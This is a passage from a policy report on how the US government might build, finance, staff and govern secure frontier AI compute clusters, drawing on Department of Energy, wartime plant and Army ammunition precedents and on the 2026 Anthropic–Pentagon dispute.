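The government could go much further and bring frontier development into one national project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but describes how the government might make such a project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.

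A single federal project would have a clearer chain of command than a hosted cluster, and no customers. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It would then have fewer sites to protect, but a single mistake or abuse of power could do more harm, and no rival developer would be there to notice. A mission cluster could adopt the board and the checkpoints without shutting down private development.

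*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop training and acquires the final model. A mission cluster meets both conditions. A hosted cluster does not, even though the government owns the plant, because the company decides what to train and keeps the result. A refuge gives the government custody of a model but no say in its training.

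For the same report, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system was built in the United States by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 percent, with a range of 11 to 61 percent. The average included 14 percentage points for a consortium of laboratories, 9 for a single contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for nationalizing a company and 3 for legally compelling one. The participants thought the government would prefer arrangements that used less coercion and gave it access to more private talent, which also favors GOCO over nationalization.

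Opinion on state control is divided. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich owners. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes state control and places the demand for it in a long line of calls for political control of new technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy. A hosted cluster would probably satisfy none of them, since it leaves the companies in private hands but makes the state a partner in their work.

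Zelikow and colleagues want a middle course, a partnership in which private firms do most of the work without much coercion, because they see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' money and skills. They would include allies, because the best AI researchers come from many countries and have to believe that their work protects more than one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes an American-led partnership with allies as one of four institutions. An allied project could recruit more widely than a weapons laboratory, but the partners would have to recognize one another's security checks, and a weakness in any country could expose the model weights.

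### A research center for AI

An FFRDC for AI would be much smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Department of Commerce. It would develop ways to measure what models can do, look for hidden dangers in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls.

The argument for using a contractor is much the same as it was in 1942. FAS says that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A research center outside the civil service could pay better and offer freedom to publish, though it still might not match the companies.

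The center would mostly study models that companies had already trained, which is far cheaper than training new ones. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. Recent centers took around 18 months to set up after they were first announced.

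Such a center could provide the government with experts who understand what an operator tells them. A field office that could not judge whether a training run was dangerous would supervise a mission cluster or a hosted one poorly. The center would not protect anyone's weights, though, so it could not replace a secure cluster.

### Security rules for private sites

The strongest alternative to the hosted cluster is a law that requires developers to secure their own sites. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched a possible system for AI. Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, and the institute would inspect the sites and have government hackers test them. It could fine a company that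 broke the rules or suspend its operations.

A milder option is for the government to make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, which it could do through purchasing rules without a new law. But a developer could avoid the rules by giving up federal business, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements might drive companies away. Another milder option is for an industry body to certify its own members, but companies would have even less incentive to join.

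*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes introducing rules in phases. In the second phase, companies would have to tell the government how they protect their weights, and the requirements could become stricter as models became more capable. The third phase would add reports on large training runs and audits of the biggest data centers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories.

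These rules could cover every frontier developer, including at data centers that already exist, while a hosted cluster would protect only the companies that moved in. The government would not have to buy chips, negotiate over weights or run a building, and it could still offer companies clearances, warnings and tests. But rules alone can't make an unsuitable building secure, and a regulator that found a serious weakness might hesitate to close a company's main data center.

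A hosted cluster would have an advantage over a private site where protection depends on something the government must do itself or prepare years ahead. The government could build shielded halls before any developer was willing to pay for them, station armed federal guards, and keep the facility secure if a developer went bankrupt or changed owners. A strict inspector with access to a private site could ask for most other protective measures.

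## Who would pay for a government-owned frontier cluster?

If the government built shielded halls before any developer would pay for them, taxpayers would cover the cost up front. Nevo expects SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Judging by prices for ordinary data centers, most of that would probably be spent on equipment that loses its value within a few years.

### The bill for one gigawatt

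According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a data center with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment costs about $38 billion. The servers, which contain the AI chips, and the network that links them account for $26 billion of that. The building, land and power connections cost the other $12 billion. Colossus 2, the largest data center in operation, is slightly smaller than one gigawatt.

People who sell the newest equipment give higher figures. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, estimates that a data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems costs $47 billion per gigawatt (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives an estimate of as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

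The yearly cost depends mainly on how long the servers stay useful. If the owner writes off $26 billion of servers in equal parts, they cost $5.2 billion a year over five years or $6.5 billion a year over four. A building that lasts 20 years adds $0.6 billion a year. Electricity adds about another $0.6 billion at the price and rate of use Epoch AI assumes, though Liu expects a power bill of $1.3 billion. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the total is between $6.4 billion and $7.7 billion a year before interest, maintenance, staff and taxes.

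With those included, Epoch AI estimates $8.5 billion a year for a typical center that a large American cloud company owns and runs. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Liu's numbers correspond to a server life of just over four years. None of these estimates includes the shielding, guards and special hardware that SL5 would require.

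| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One-gigawatt cluster, purchase price | 38 |
| Its servers and network, written off over four to five years | 5.2–6.5 a year |
| The whole cluster, including interest and running costs | 8.5 a year |
| Department of Energy budget, fiscal 2026 | 49.1 |
| All management and operating contracts, fiscal 2023 | 36.7 |
| Department's science budget, fiscal 2026 | 8.25 |
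| El Capitan supercomputer, purchase price | About 0.6 |

Buying one cluster would cost more than the Department of Energy committed in a year to all the contractors that run its laboratories and weapons plants. Depreciation on the servers alone would equal 11 to 13 percent of the department's budget every year. The cluster's full yearly cost would slightly exceed the department's science budget, which supports ten national laboratories. The budget figures come from the department's *Budget in Brief* (2026), and the contract total comes from GAO's *Inspector General’s Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors’ Costs Need Improvement* (2025).

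El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. It cost about $600 million and draws roughly 30 megawatts. That is about $20 million per megawatt, somewhat less than the $26 million Epoch AI allows for servers and networks. The government does not seem to overpay for computers, but it buys much smaller ones than the AI industry does. For the cost of one gigawatt cluster, the Department of Energy could buy about 60 machines at El Capitan's price.

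### Servers and the federal budget

Most servers still work after five years, but they lose value because newer ones do more with the same electricity, and a site has only so much electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single operating site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These trends imply that the largest sites get roughly 40 percent more computing from each watt every year. At that rate, a four-year-old server would do about a quarter of the work of a new one on the same power.

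A developer can order new servers as soon as a chipmaker offers them, but a federal agency usually starts preparing its budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Congress may then change the amount. In April 2026 a House committee approved about $4 billion less for the Department of Energy than the administration had requested for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. That difference equals most of a year's depreciation on the cluster's servers.

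The agency would also have to guess the price. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers costs about $7.8 million, up from about $4 million for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware. An agency that had requested $4 billion for 1,000 of the older racks could buy only about 510 of the new ones. Budgeting by the gigawatt would reduce this problem, because each new rack does more computing and, according to Epoch AI, the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat.

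Congress can let an agency keep money for several years, and often does so for large projects, but the money is still not secure. In its 2027 request, the administration proposed canceling $15.2 billion of unspent infrastructure funds. It also proposed taking $1.2 billion from older infrastructure funds to run new AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge and upgrade the sites for them. The budget of one of the department's energy offices fell from $3.1 billion in 2025 to $1.9 billion in 2026. A developer would hesitate to move its main training runs to a site whose upkeep funding could shrink that quickly.

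Large projects also need approval inside the department. According to Legis1, GAO counted 80 capital projects there with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. A single cluster could increase that total by more than half. The department has proposed limiting some independent reviews and delegating more decisions on projects of up to $300 million, but a gigawatt cluster would cost more than 100 times that amount.

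The management and operating contract would cause little of the delay. Officials can add work to such a contract within weeks, and the operator could buy the servers. GAO found that purchases from subcontractors generally made up 30 to 50 percent of operators' costs in 2015. But someone would have to audit a very large purchase, and the department's Inspector General has struggled to predict what such audits cost. In 2021 the office estimated that auditing operators' costs would require $18.7 million a year, and later raised the estimate to $43.7 million.

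Government nuclear plants could tolerate late funding for upgrades because their product did not go out of date. The uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, opened in 1952 and ran until 2013. Uranium from its oldest equipment was as useful as uranium of the same grade from a new plant. If Congress approved an upgrade a year late, Paducah's electricity costs were higher than necessary, but the plant could still produce usable uranium. After a similar delay, a training cluster might no longer be able to produce a competitive model.

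### Leaving the servers to the developer

The government could avoid most of this by owning only the long-lived assets. It would pay for the land, the shielded building, the power connection and the guards, and the developer would buy or lease the servers. At Epoch AI's prices, the government's capital cost would drop from $38 billion to $12 billion plus the cost of the extra security. Spread over 20 years, the $12 billion would take about 1 percent of the department's budget each year.

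Private lenders already finance the two parts separately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed to lend it $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

Five other project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing power for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the first lease lasts ten years, with options for ten more. The lenders evidently expect the building to stay useful much longer than the chips.

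Anthropic announced this expansion when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. If investors will lend that much to a young company, a developer probably doesn't need the Treasury to buy its servers. Public money could pay for the security that a commercial landlord would leave out.

Those security requirements would make the loans riskier, however. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the equipment. They couldn't do that if an SL5 site had to destroy its used equipment, so they would want a higher interest rate or a guarantee from someone else.

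Anthropic's deal gives a rough idea of what a guarantee is worth. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the chip sale, backs $30 billion of the debt. The larger guaranteed loan, for $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unguaranteed loan pays 8.5 percent. The difference of 2.75 points would come to $825 million a year on $30 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. If the government took Broadcom's place at a secure site, it would take back some of the risk it had tried to leave to the developer.

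### Hardware in exchange for computing time

A company could also give the government servers in return for computing time, much as AMD invested in Lux. The partners would have to agree on what each contribution was worth. A developer that supplied $26 billion of servers for a $12 billion government building would have paid 68 percent of the total purchase price. But it would need to replace the servers every four or five years, so if the government also paid for electricity, the developer would bear 81 to 84 percent of the yearly cost. The government could therefore claim almost a third of the computing time based on purchase price, but less than a fifth based on yearly cost.

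Congress would have reason to object to a swap of this size. Federal agencies generally may not supplement their budgets from outside sources without legal authority, because Congress controls agencies partly by limiting their funding. An agency that received billions of dollars' worth of computing from a developer might also find it harder to enforce security rules against that developer.

Contributions suit a small facility better, such as the pilot center IFP proposes. By RAND's estimate, even an enterprise-scale center would cost less than 1 percent as much as a gigawatt cluster. Several companies could split that cost without asking for much computing time in return.

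### The Defense Plant Corporation

A state corporation could build the whole cluster and lease it to a developer. The United States did this with factories in the Second World War. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender from the Depression, created the Defense Plant Corporation to finance them. By 1945 it had committed about $9 billion to some 2,300 projects, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The largest share went to plants for aircraft and their engines. The corporation also paid for steel mills, aluminum and synthetic rubber plants, and two oil pipelines from Texas to the East Coast.

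Typically, a company planned a factory and the Army, the Navy or another agency confirmed that the war effort needed it. The corporation paid for and owned the factory, while the company supervised construction and ran it under a lease. A company that worked only for the military often paid rent of a dollar a year, since it would have passed any higher rent back to the government in its prices. Other tenants commonly paid rent based on their output or sales. Many leases gave the company an option to buy the factory at a price based on its original cost and depreciation.

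The arrangement also let the parent corporation start a factory without waiting for Congress to fund it specifically, because the corporation could borrow from the Treasury under general authority from Congress. The military departments often agreed to request the money later and repay the corporation.

After the war, the government recovered far more of its investment in some facilities than in others. In 1946 U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for a steel mill at Geneva, Utah, that had cost about $200 million. The next year, Texas Eastern paid about $143 million for the two pipelines, which had cost about $146 million. The pipelines could carry natural gas to large cities for decades, whereas the mill was far from most steel buyers. The government also used some sales to increase competition. Reynolds and Kaiser took over aluminum plants that Alcoa had run during the war, which ended Alcoa's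 near-monopoly. The government kept the synthetic rubber plants until 1955.

A similar corporation could order SL5 buildings and hardware before it had a tenant, and could evict a developer that broke the security rules. It would save little on interest. If it borrowed $26 billion for servers at 4.5 percent and repaid the loan in five equal yearly payments, each payment would be about $5.9 billion. Each would be about $6.1 billion at 5.75 percent, the rate in Anthropic's deal, which had a guarantee from Broadcom.

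The wartime sales suggest that reselling computer equipment would recover little of its cost. The Utah mill sold for only a quarter of what it cost, though it was still usable as a mill. Five-year-old servers would be worth little, and the security rules might not allow their sale at all. The rent would therefore have to cover almost the full price within five years. If the tenant failed after two years, the corporation would have a large debt and servers that were losing value every month.

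The budget rules have also changed since 1940. If a federal corporation bought the servers today, the budget would normally count their full price as spending up front. Since a reform in 1990, federal loans and guarantees count mainly at their expected cost to the government, such as losses from borrowers who don't repay. The Department of Energy used this approach when it asked for $200 million for 2027 to support loans to power projects. If officials expected to lose 10 percent of a $26 billion loan for servers, Congress would need to provide $2.6 billion, compared with about $26 billion to buy the servers. The rules therefore favor lending to a private owner over federal ownership.

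### Can the government keep pace?

Some critics think the government should not try to compete with the AI industry at all. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood attacks a 2024 proposal for the government to build its own AI chips, data centers and applications. Lockwood, who left a federal supercomputing center and later joined Microsoft, considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Experts with these skills can easily find work in industry, and Lockwood argues that higher pay alone would not keep them in government because they also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports very strong performers. A company that is struggling to hire and build fast enough for its own needs has little reason to divert staff or building capacity to a customer as slow as the government.

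In separate working notes, Lockwood argues that a 50-megawatt data center is big by the government's standards but not by industry's, and that politics influences where the government builds. Budget swings of 8 percent make it hard to keep staff and partners. Lockwood also thinks paying customers push suppliers harder than public researchers do. A government supercomputer that opens a year late delays scientists' results, but a delay of a few months can cost an AI company a great deal of money.

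The cost of staying at the frontier supports this argument. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will be about 2.3 times as large a year from now. A government that started with one gigawatt would need another 1.3 gigawatts to keep up. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $49 billion, as much as the Department of Energy's budget for 2026.

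A GOCO cluster avoids part of the staffing problem because the operator can pay more than the civil service does. Lockwood defends this kind of arrangement, citing the contractors that run Oak Ridge and Los Alamos as evidence that the government can provide national computing infrastructure without doing everything itself. The objection is strongest against a mission cluster that tries to beat the developers at general-purpose AI, because in a hosted cluster the developer would bring its own researchers and could bring its own servers.

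The government would still have to build quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that companies took, or expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began. Buildings can go out of date too. Liu's figures imply about 280 kilowatts per rack, including overheads, and a hall designed for equipment that produces less heat might need new wiring and cooling to hold such racks. In a shielded hall, every new pipe or cable would have to pass through the enclosure without letting signals escape.

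A small secure facility would not need to keep up with most of this race. A weight refuge only has to run finished models, and by RAND's estimate even the enterprise-scale version would cost about half as much as El Capitan. Its servers would also stay useful longer, because if they can run a model when it arrives, they can still run it five years later, although a newer model may need more memory. Lockwood, too, thinks the government has a special interest in the safety and security of AI. Costs would rise if the facility took on more work. IFP eventually wants secure centers large enough to support programs that find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure.

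A small facility would not protect a frontier model during training, because a developer would be unlikely to train its best model on a site a tenth the size of its rivals'. A hosted cluster would therefore have to grow with the industry. The developer could pay for the servers, as it does now, but someone would also have to pay for the extra security. If the government paid, Congress would have to justify subsidizing a private company. If the developer paid through its rent, competitors in ordinary data centers would have lower costs unless the law required them to meet the same security standard.

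## Could a company with commercial customers be the operator?

A developer that paid rent for a secure site would have to earn the money by selling its models, which is hard to do from a secure site. The Department of Energy's traditional test is that an operator's work be separate from its other business. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, meets that test because it doesn't sell warheads to anyone else, but a developer's main business is selling the models that the cluster would produce.

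Copying the weights to ordinary data centers to serve customers would undo the site's protection. The developer could instead keep the weights at the site and sell only the model's answers, but then the limit on outbound data would also limit its sales.

A limit of 3 megabytes a second would let about 43 billion words a day leave the site. At $10 for every 750,000 words, the developer would take in about $210 million a year, while a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $8.5 billion a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Covering that cost would require a limit about 40 times higher, which would let a thief who took over the whole channel remove 2 terabytes of weights in under five hours instead of eight days. Customers might pay much more per word for a finished computer program than for conversation, so the gap between revenue and cost could be smaller. But the SL5 draft is stricter than this example,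 because its air-gapped network has no connection to the public.

### Two companies that advised the Air Force

Commercial interests can also make a contractor's advice suspect, even without proof that the advice is biased. Project RAND's scientists studied intercontinental warfare and recommended ways to improve the Air Force, while their employer, Douglas Aircraft, sold the Air Force planes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*, the project's broad scope and potential influence raised concern about conflicts of interest, and certainly about the appearance of them.

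When RAND separated from Douglas on May 14, 1948, it needed outside money. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

The engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge had a similar conflict of interest when it coordinated the Air Force's missile builders in the 1950s, because its main financial backer, Thompson Products, made missile components. Ramo-Wooldridge's severest critics, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’*, called it "another private contractor pursuing its stockholders' interests first and the government's interest second". Neither its promise to stay out of missile hardware nor its separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, satisfied these critics.

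In 1959 a House committee acknowledged that the early missile program had succeeded, but said the subsidiary had to become a nonprofit if it wanted any future with the Air Force. The subsidiary chose to remain a business, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which took over the work in 1960. Simon Ramo, one of the firm's founders, later said he had suggested this because his firm was bound to fall into a conflict of interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great*.

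Both companies were helping the government decide what to buy from their own industry. A developer would be in a similar position if it ran a mission cluster, where the government trains its own models, and the developer's findings influenced which companies' models the government bought. Running a weight refuge would be worse, because the developer would hold its competitors' most valuable files. Those competitors would surely refuse to send them.

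These precedents are weaker evidence against letting a developer train its own models in a hosted cluster, because the developer would not be advising the government. The Army's ammunition plants are a closer comparison.

### Lake City's civilian customers

The Lake City Army Ammunition Plant, near Kansas City, is a GOCO facility that makes more rifle rounds for the US military than any other plant and also supplies gun shops. Title 10 of the United States Code makes it national policy to encourage companies to use the Army's GOCO ammunition plants, including for commercial purposes. Operators made commercial sales at four of the five plants GAO examined in *Army Ammunition* (2022). A company can therefore lawfully make goods for its own customers at a GOCO site if Congress has allowed it.

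The Army agreed to this because it wanted spare capacity. After ammunition ran short in the early years of the war on terror, it required Lake City's operator to be able to make more than 1.6 billion rounds a year. The operator could keep the spare machines ready or use them to make rounds for the commercial market, and it chose commercial production, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) in *AR-15 ammunition at a crime scene* (2025). In 2021 the Army bought about 434 million rounds, less than half of the plant's output. Army officials have estimated that commercial production saves $25 million to $35 million a year. A spokesperson later put the savings at about $50 million, according to ICIJ's *Mexican cartels overpower police with ammunition made for the US military* (2026).

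Olin Winchester won the current $8 billion contract in 2019. It can run for up to ten years and covers operating the plant and supplying ammunition. The Army doesn't pay separately for operations and routine maintenance, so Olin Winchester has to recover those costs through the price of its products. The company pays ordinary maintenance costs of up to $150,000 and unusual ones of up to $250,000. The government spent more than $860 million on improvements and maintenance in the two decades to the end of 2023.

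Dividing costs between military and civilian customers is difficult. Army officials told GAO that the government should benefit when a company sells goods made on government equipment, whether through lower operating costs, cheaper ammunition or a share of the profits. If commercial sales cover too little of a plant's overhead, the Army pays for work it didn't order. At one plant, the Army paid an extra $15.7 million in 2019 because it had not spread operating costs over all customers.

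Security adds to these costs. One operator told GAO that it had about 70 armed guards at its Army plant, while its similar commercial plant had a single guard shack. Officials at one plant warned that its products might be too expensive for the commercial market if prices covered the full cost of running the site. A developer paying for SL5 protection would face the same problem, but the sums would be far larger.

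GAO also found that operators at four of the five plants saw too little reason to invest, because they didn't expect to earn the money back before their contracts ended. The Army had tried contracts of up to 25 years, but officials said these had not produced the investment they wanted. Contract length may be less of a problem for a developer, which has to recover the cost of its servers within about five years anyway.

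### What the Army doesn't know about the buyers

Lake City's operator sells to distributors, resellers and shops, and the Army doesn't track the rounds after that. Between 2017 and 2024, police across the country recovered more than 79,500 casings of the types most often used in AR-15 rifles and entered them in a federal database. About 29 percent came from Lake City. The plant's huge output probably explains much of that share, and ICIJ says the vast majority of the plant's civilian cartridges have undoubtedly gone to ordinary gun owners.

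The plant's .50-caliber rounds, which can destroy vehicles and light aircraft, have caused a separate controversy. Federal agents have seized more than 40,000 .50-caliber rounds in states bordering Mexico since 2012, and about a third came from Lake City. Mexican authorities also found the plant's casings after cartel attacks on police.

In a letter to the Pentagon and the Justice Department, Senator Warren and four other senators cited reports that the contract lets the operator use spare equipment for "approved commercial" production (Senator Warren's office, 2026). But in January 2025, senior Army officials told members of Congress that they did not "vet or approve commercial sales". The Army apparently approves the production without checking the buyers. The Pentagon has also refused to release full production figures, arguing that they contain the operator's proprietary data.

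The political dispute has gone on for years. In 2024, attorneys general representing 19 states and the District of Columbia asked the White House to investigate, and 27 Republican attorneys general replied that ending commercial production would harm military readiness and make ammunition more expensive. In March 2026, Warren and others introduced a bill to stop the sales, according to ICIJ's *Lawmakers seek to stop sales to the public of ammunition* (2026).

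In 2000, Congress prohibited the Pentagon from selling armor-piercing .50-caliber ammunition to the public, but such rounds from Lake City still reached civilian dealers. One distributor said it had bought rounds left over from a canceled government contract. A company that the plant's operator had hired to dismantle unwanted ammunition sold new rounds containing Lake City parts. A ban on selling a dangerous AI model to certain customers would also have to cover resellers and any new models made from it.

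A cartridge can be fired only once, but someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model indefinitely. Selling a model's answers is therefore more like selling cartridges, and copying its weights to a less secure site is more like giving away the plant. Lake City is a reasonable precedent for allowing commercial work at a government site, but only if the weights stay there. It also shows why the government should decide before production starts what it needs to know about the customers.

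### Paying the staff

GOCO operators don't have to follow civil service pay scales, but federal law limits how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse under a cost-based contract. The limit was about $670,000 a year in 2025. Going by FAS's figures, senior researchers at AI companies often earn a million dollars or more. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. An operator can also pay the difference itself, but a company that exists only to run one site has little income besides its fee.

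Paying staff in company shares is another obstacle. AI developers use shares to attract staff, but under federal cost rules the government does not reimburse pay whose value depends on a company's share price. A single-site operator would also have no attractive shares to offer. If its parent company offered its own shares, the engineers who guarded the network boundary would profit when the parent released a model sooner. Ramo-Wooldridge's critics worried about the same conflict, except that here the employees would be stockholders too.

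In a hosted cluster, the developer could pay its researchers from its own revenue. Only the staff responsible for security would have to work for someone else, and the government would not need to compete for the industry's highest-paid people.

### Foreign researchers and publication

US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, which would exclude many of the developers' technical staff. The law would not automatically require clearances in a hosted cluster, because a company's weights are not classified. The government could write separate rules for the site and decide each case on the evidence. It made exceptions during the Manhattan Project, when Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen as his team achieved the first chain reaction. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a foreign scientist who spied for the Soviet Union.

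A developer could let researchers without full access work on small models outside the weight enclaves while approved colleagues ran the main model. More of the staff could then contribute, but problems would take longer to fix. The person who designed a training method is often the best person to explain why it failed, but might not have permission to see the failed run.

Publication would also cause conflict. Many scientists want to publish, and AI developers release technical and safety reports about their models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Government security staff might want to remove details that could help an attacker, while the developer might want to hide embarrassing test results and cite security as the reason. A reviewer from outside both organizations, with a short deadline, could decide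 which details would be dangerous to publish.

### Who would own the weights?

The government would not own a model just because it owned the machines that trained it. Olin Winchester, for example, sells cartridges that it makes on the Army's machines. Ownership of the model would depend more on the agreement under which the developer uses the machines than on who owns them.

At the Department of Energy's research facilities, scientists who intend to publish can usually get machine time free. Companies can often keep their results private if they pay the full cost. A developer in a hosted cluster would want a private, paid agreement like this, but with much stronger protection for its weights.

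A management and operating contract would be riskier for the developer. The government normally receives unlimited rights to data first produced under such a contract, which let it copy the data, disclose them and use them for any purpose. If a developer running a mission cluster also trained a commercial model there, it would need a separate agreement to keep the government from claiming the same rights to that model.

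Ownership gets harder to divide when government money improves a company's existing model. If the government trains a developer's model further on classified data, the training changes the developer's weights, so the new model contains the work of both. Engineers could subtract the old weights from the new ones and store the changes in a separate file, but that file would be useless without the original model. The government would therefore need a lasting license to the original, and the developer would need an assurance that it would not become responsible for classified data contained in the new weights.

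It is also unclear how far US copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them, so developers depend heavily on keeping them secret. A contract that left the developer as owner but let officials disclose the weights to other contractors could destroy most of their commercial value. The government could still ask for something in return for its investment, such as rent or cheaper access to the finished model.

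### Directing an operator that knows more

When the Air Force began developing ballistic missiles, neither it nor industry had enough expertise to manage the program, according to a declassified document released by the NRO, the agency that runs US spy satellites. The Air Force gave a single office, the Western Development Division, authority over technical and purchasing decisions, and Ramo-Wooldridge assembled the scientists and engineers to support it. The Air Force could ask these experts whether the missile manufacturers' designs would work instead of taking the manufacturers' word for it.

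The Army and the Atomic Energy Commission's successors have had less specialized help, but Groves used a similar method at Hanford, where DuPont needed the Chicago scientists' approval for its technical decisions. For AI, CAISI or a nonprofit research center could check an operator's work. The reviewer would need access to training records and enough computing power to repeat important tests, since the operator could otherwise choose which results to show.

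Officials could enforce some rules without understanding how to train a model, such as a limit on the site's data or a requirement that two people approve a transfer. Judging whether an unexpected ability in a half-trained model is dangerous takes much more expertise, and the operator would have a commercial reason to call the ability harmless. The government would need its own experts at the site to make such decisions, with authority to pause the run.

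The government would also have to make clear which officials were in charge. GAO found that the Army had not updated an important agreement on the management of its ammunition plants since 2004, although many roles had changed. Officials at one plant blamed poor coordination with headquarters for the purchase of a $2.8 million machine that could not do the work it was bought for. The Army has made ammunition for more than two centuries, so a lack of technical knowledge was unlikely to be the problem. Hiring AI experts would not help much if several agencies could give the operator conflicting orders.

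### Replacing an operator with secret methods

The government has replaced operators at Los Alamos and Lake City without moving either facility. Most of Los Alamos's staff stayed each time, and Olin Winchester could use the Army's machines at Lake City to make standard cartridges. At Hanford, DuPont had given up its patents, which made it easier for General Electric to take over.

A developer that ran a mission cluster would bring unpublished code, methods for preparing data, and staff who knew why earlier training runs had failed. If the government replaced it, those staff might return to the parent company. A new operator could run the existing model with only the weights and some software, but it might not be able to train a better one. The government's threat to replace the developer would then hardly be credible, and the developer could ask for better terms at each contract renewal.

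The contract could reduce this dependence by giving the government a permanent license to all the code and methods used for its models. The operator would have to keep the training code, records of the data and saved copies of partly trained models at the site. Once a year, a separate team could try to continue a training run from those materials without the operator's help. Written instructions often leave out steps that experienced staff take for granted, and a trial would reveal the missing steps while those staff were still there to explain them.

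Developers would resist sharing their methods with a possible competitor. The government could limit the license to its own models at that site and agree that any replacement operator would be a nonprofit, but it would probably still have to pay a lot for the license.

A hosted cluster largely avoids this problem. A departing developer would take its weights and methods, and another could move into the building. The government would need to be able to replace only the site contractor, whose work on guards and networks is much less secret.

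### The dispute over Claude

The government can also fall out with a developer over how to use a model. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

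In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept that language within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion.

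Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court panel in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 law.

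On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

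Anthropic's restrictions were known, but the Pentagon changed its policy after the two had started working together. An agreement for a secure cluster would therefore have to list the permitted uses and specify what happens if either side later wants to change them. Otherwise a developer could withdraw its help during a crisis, or officials could demand new uses once the developer depended on the site.

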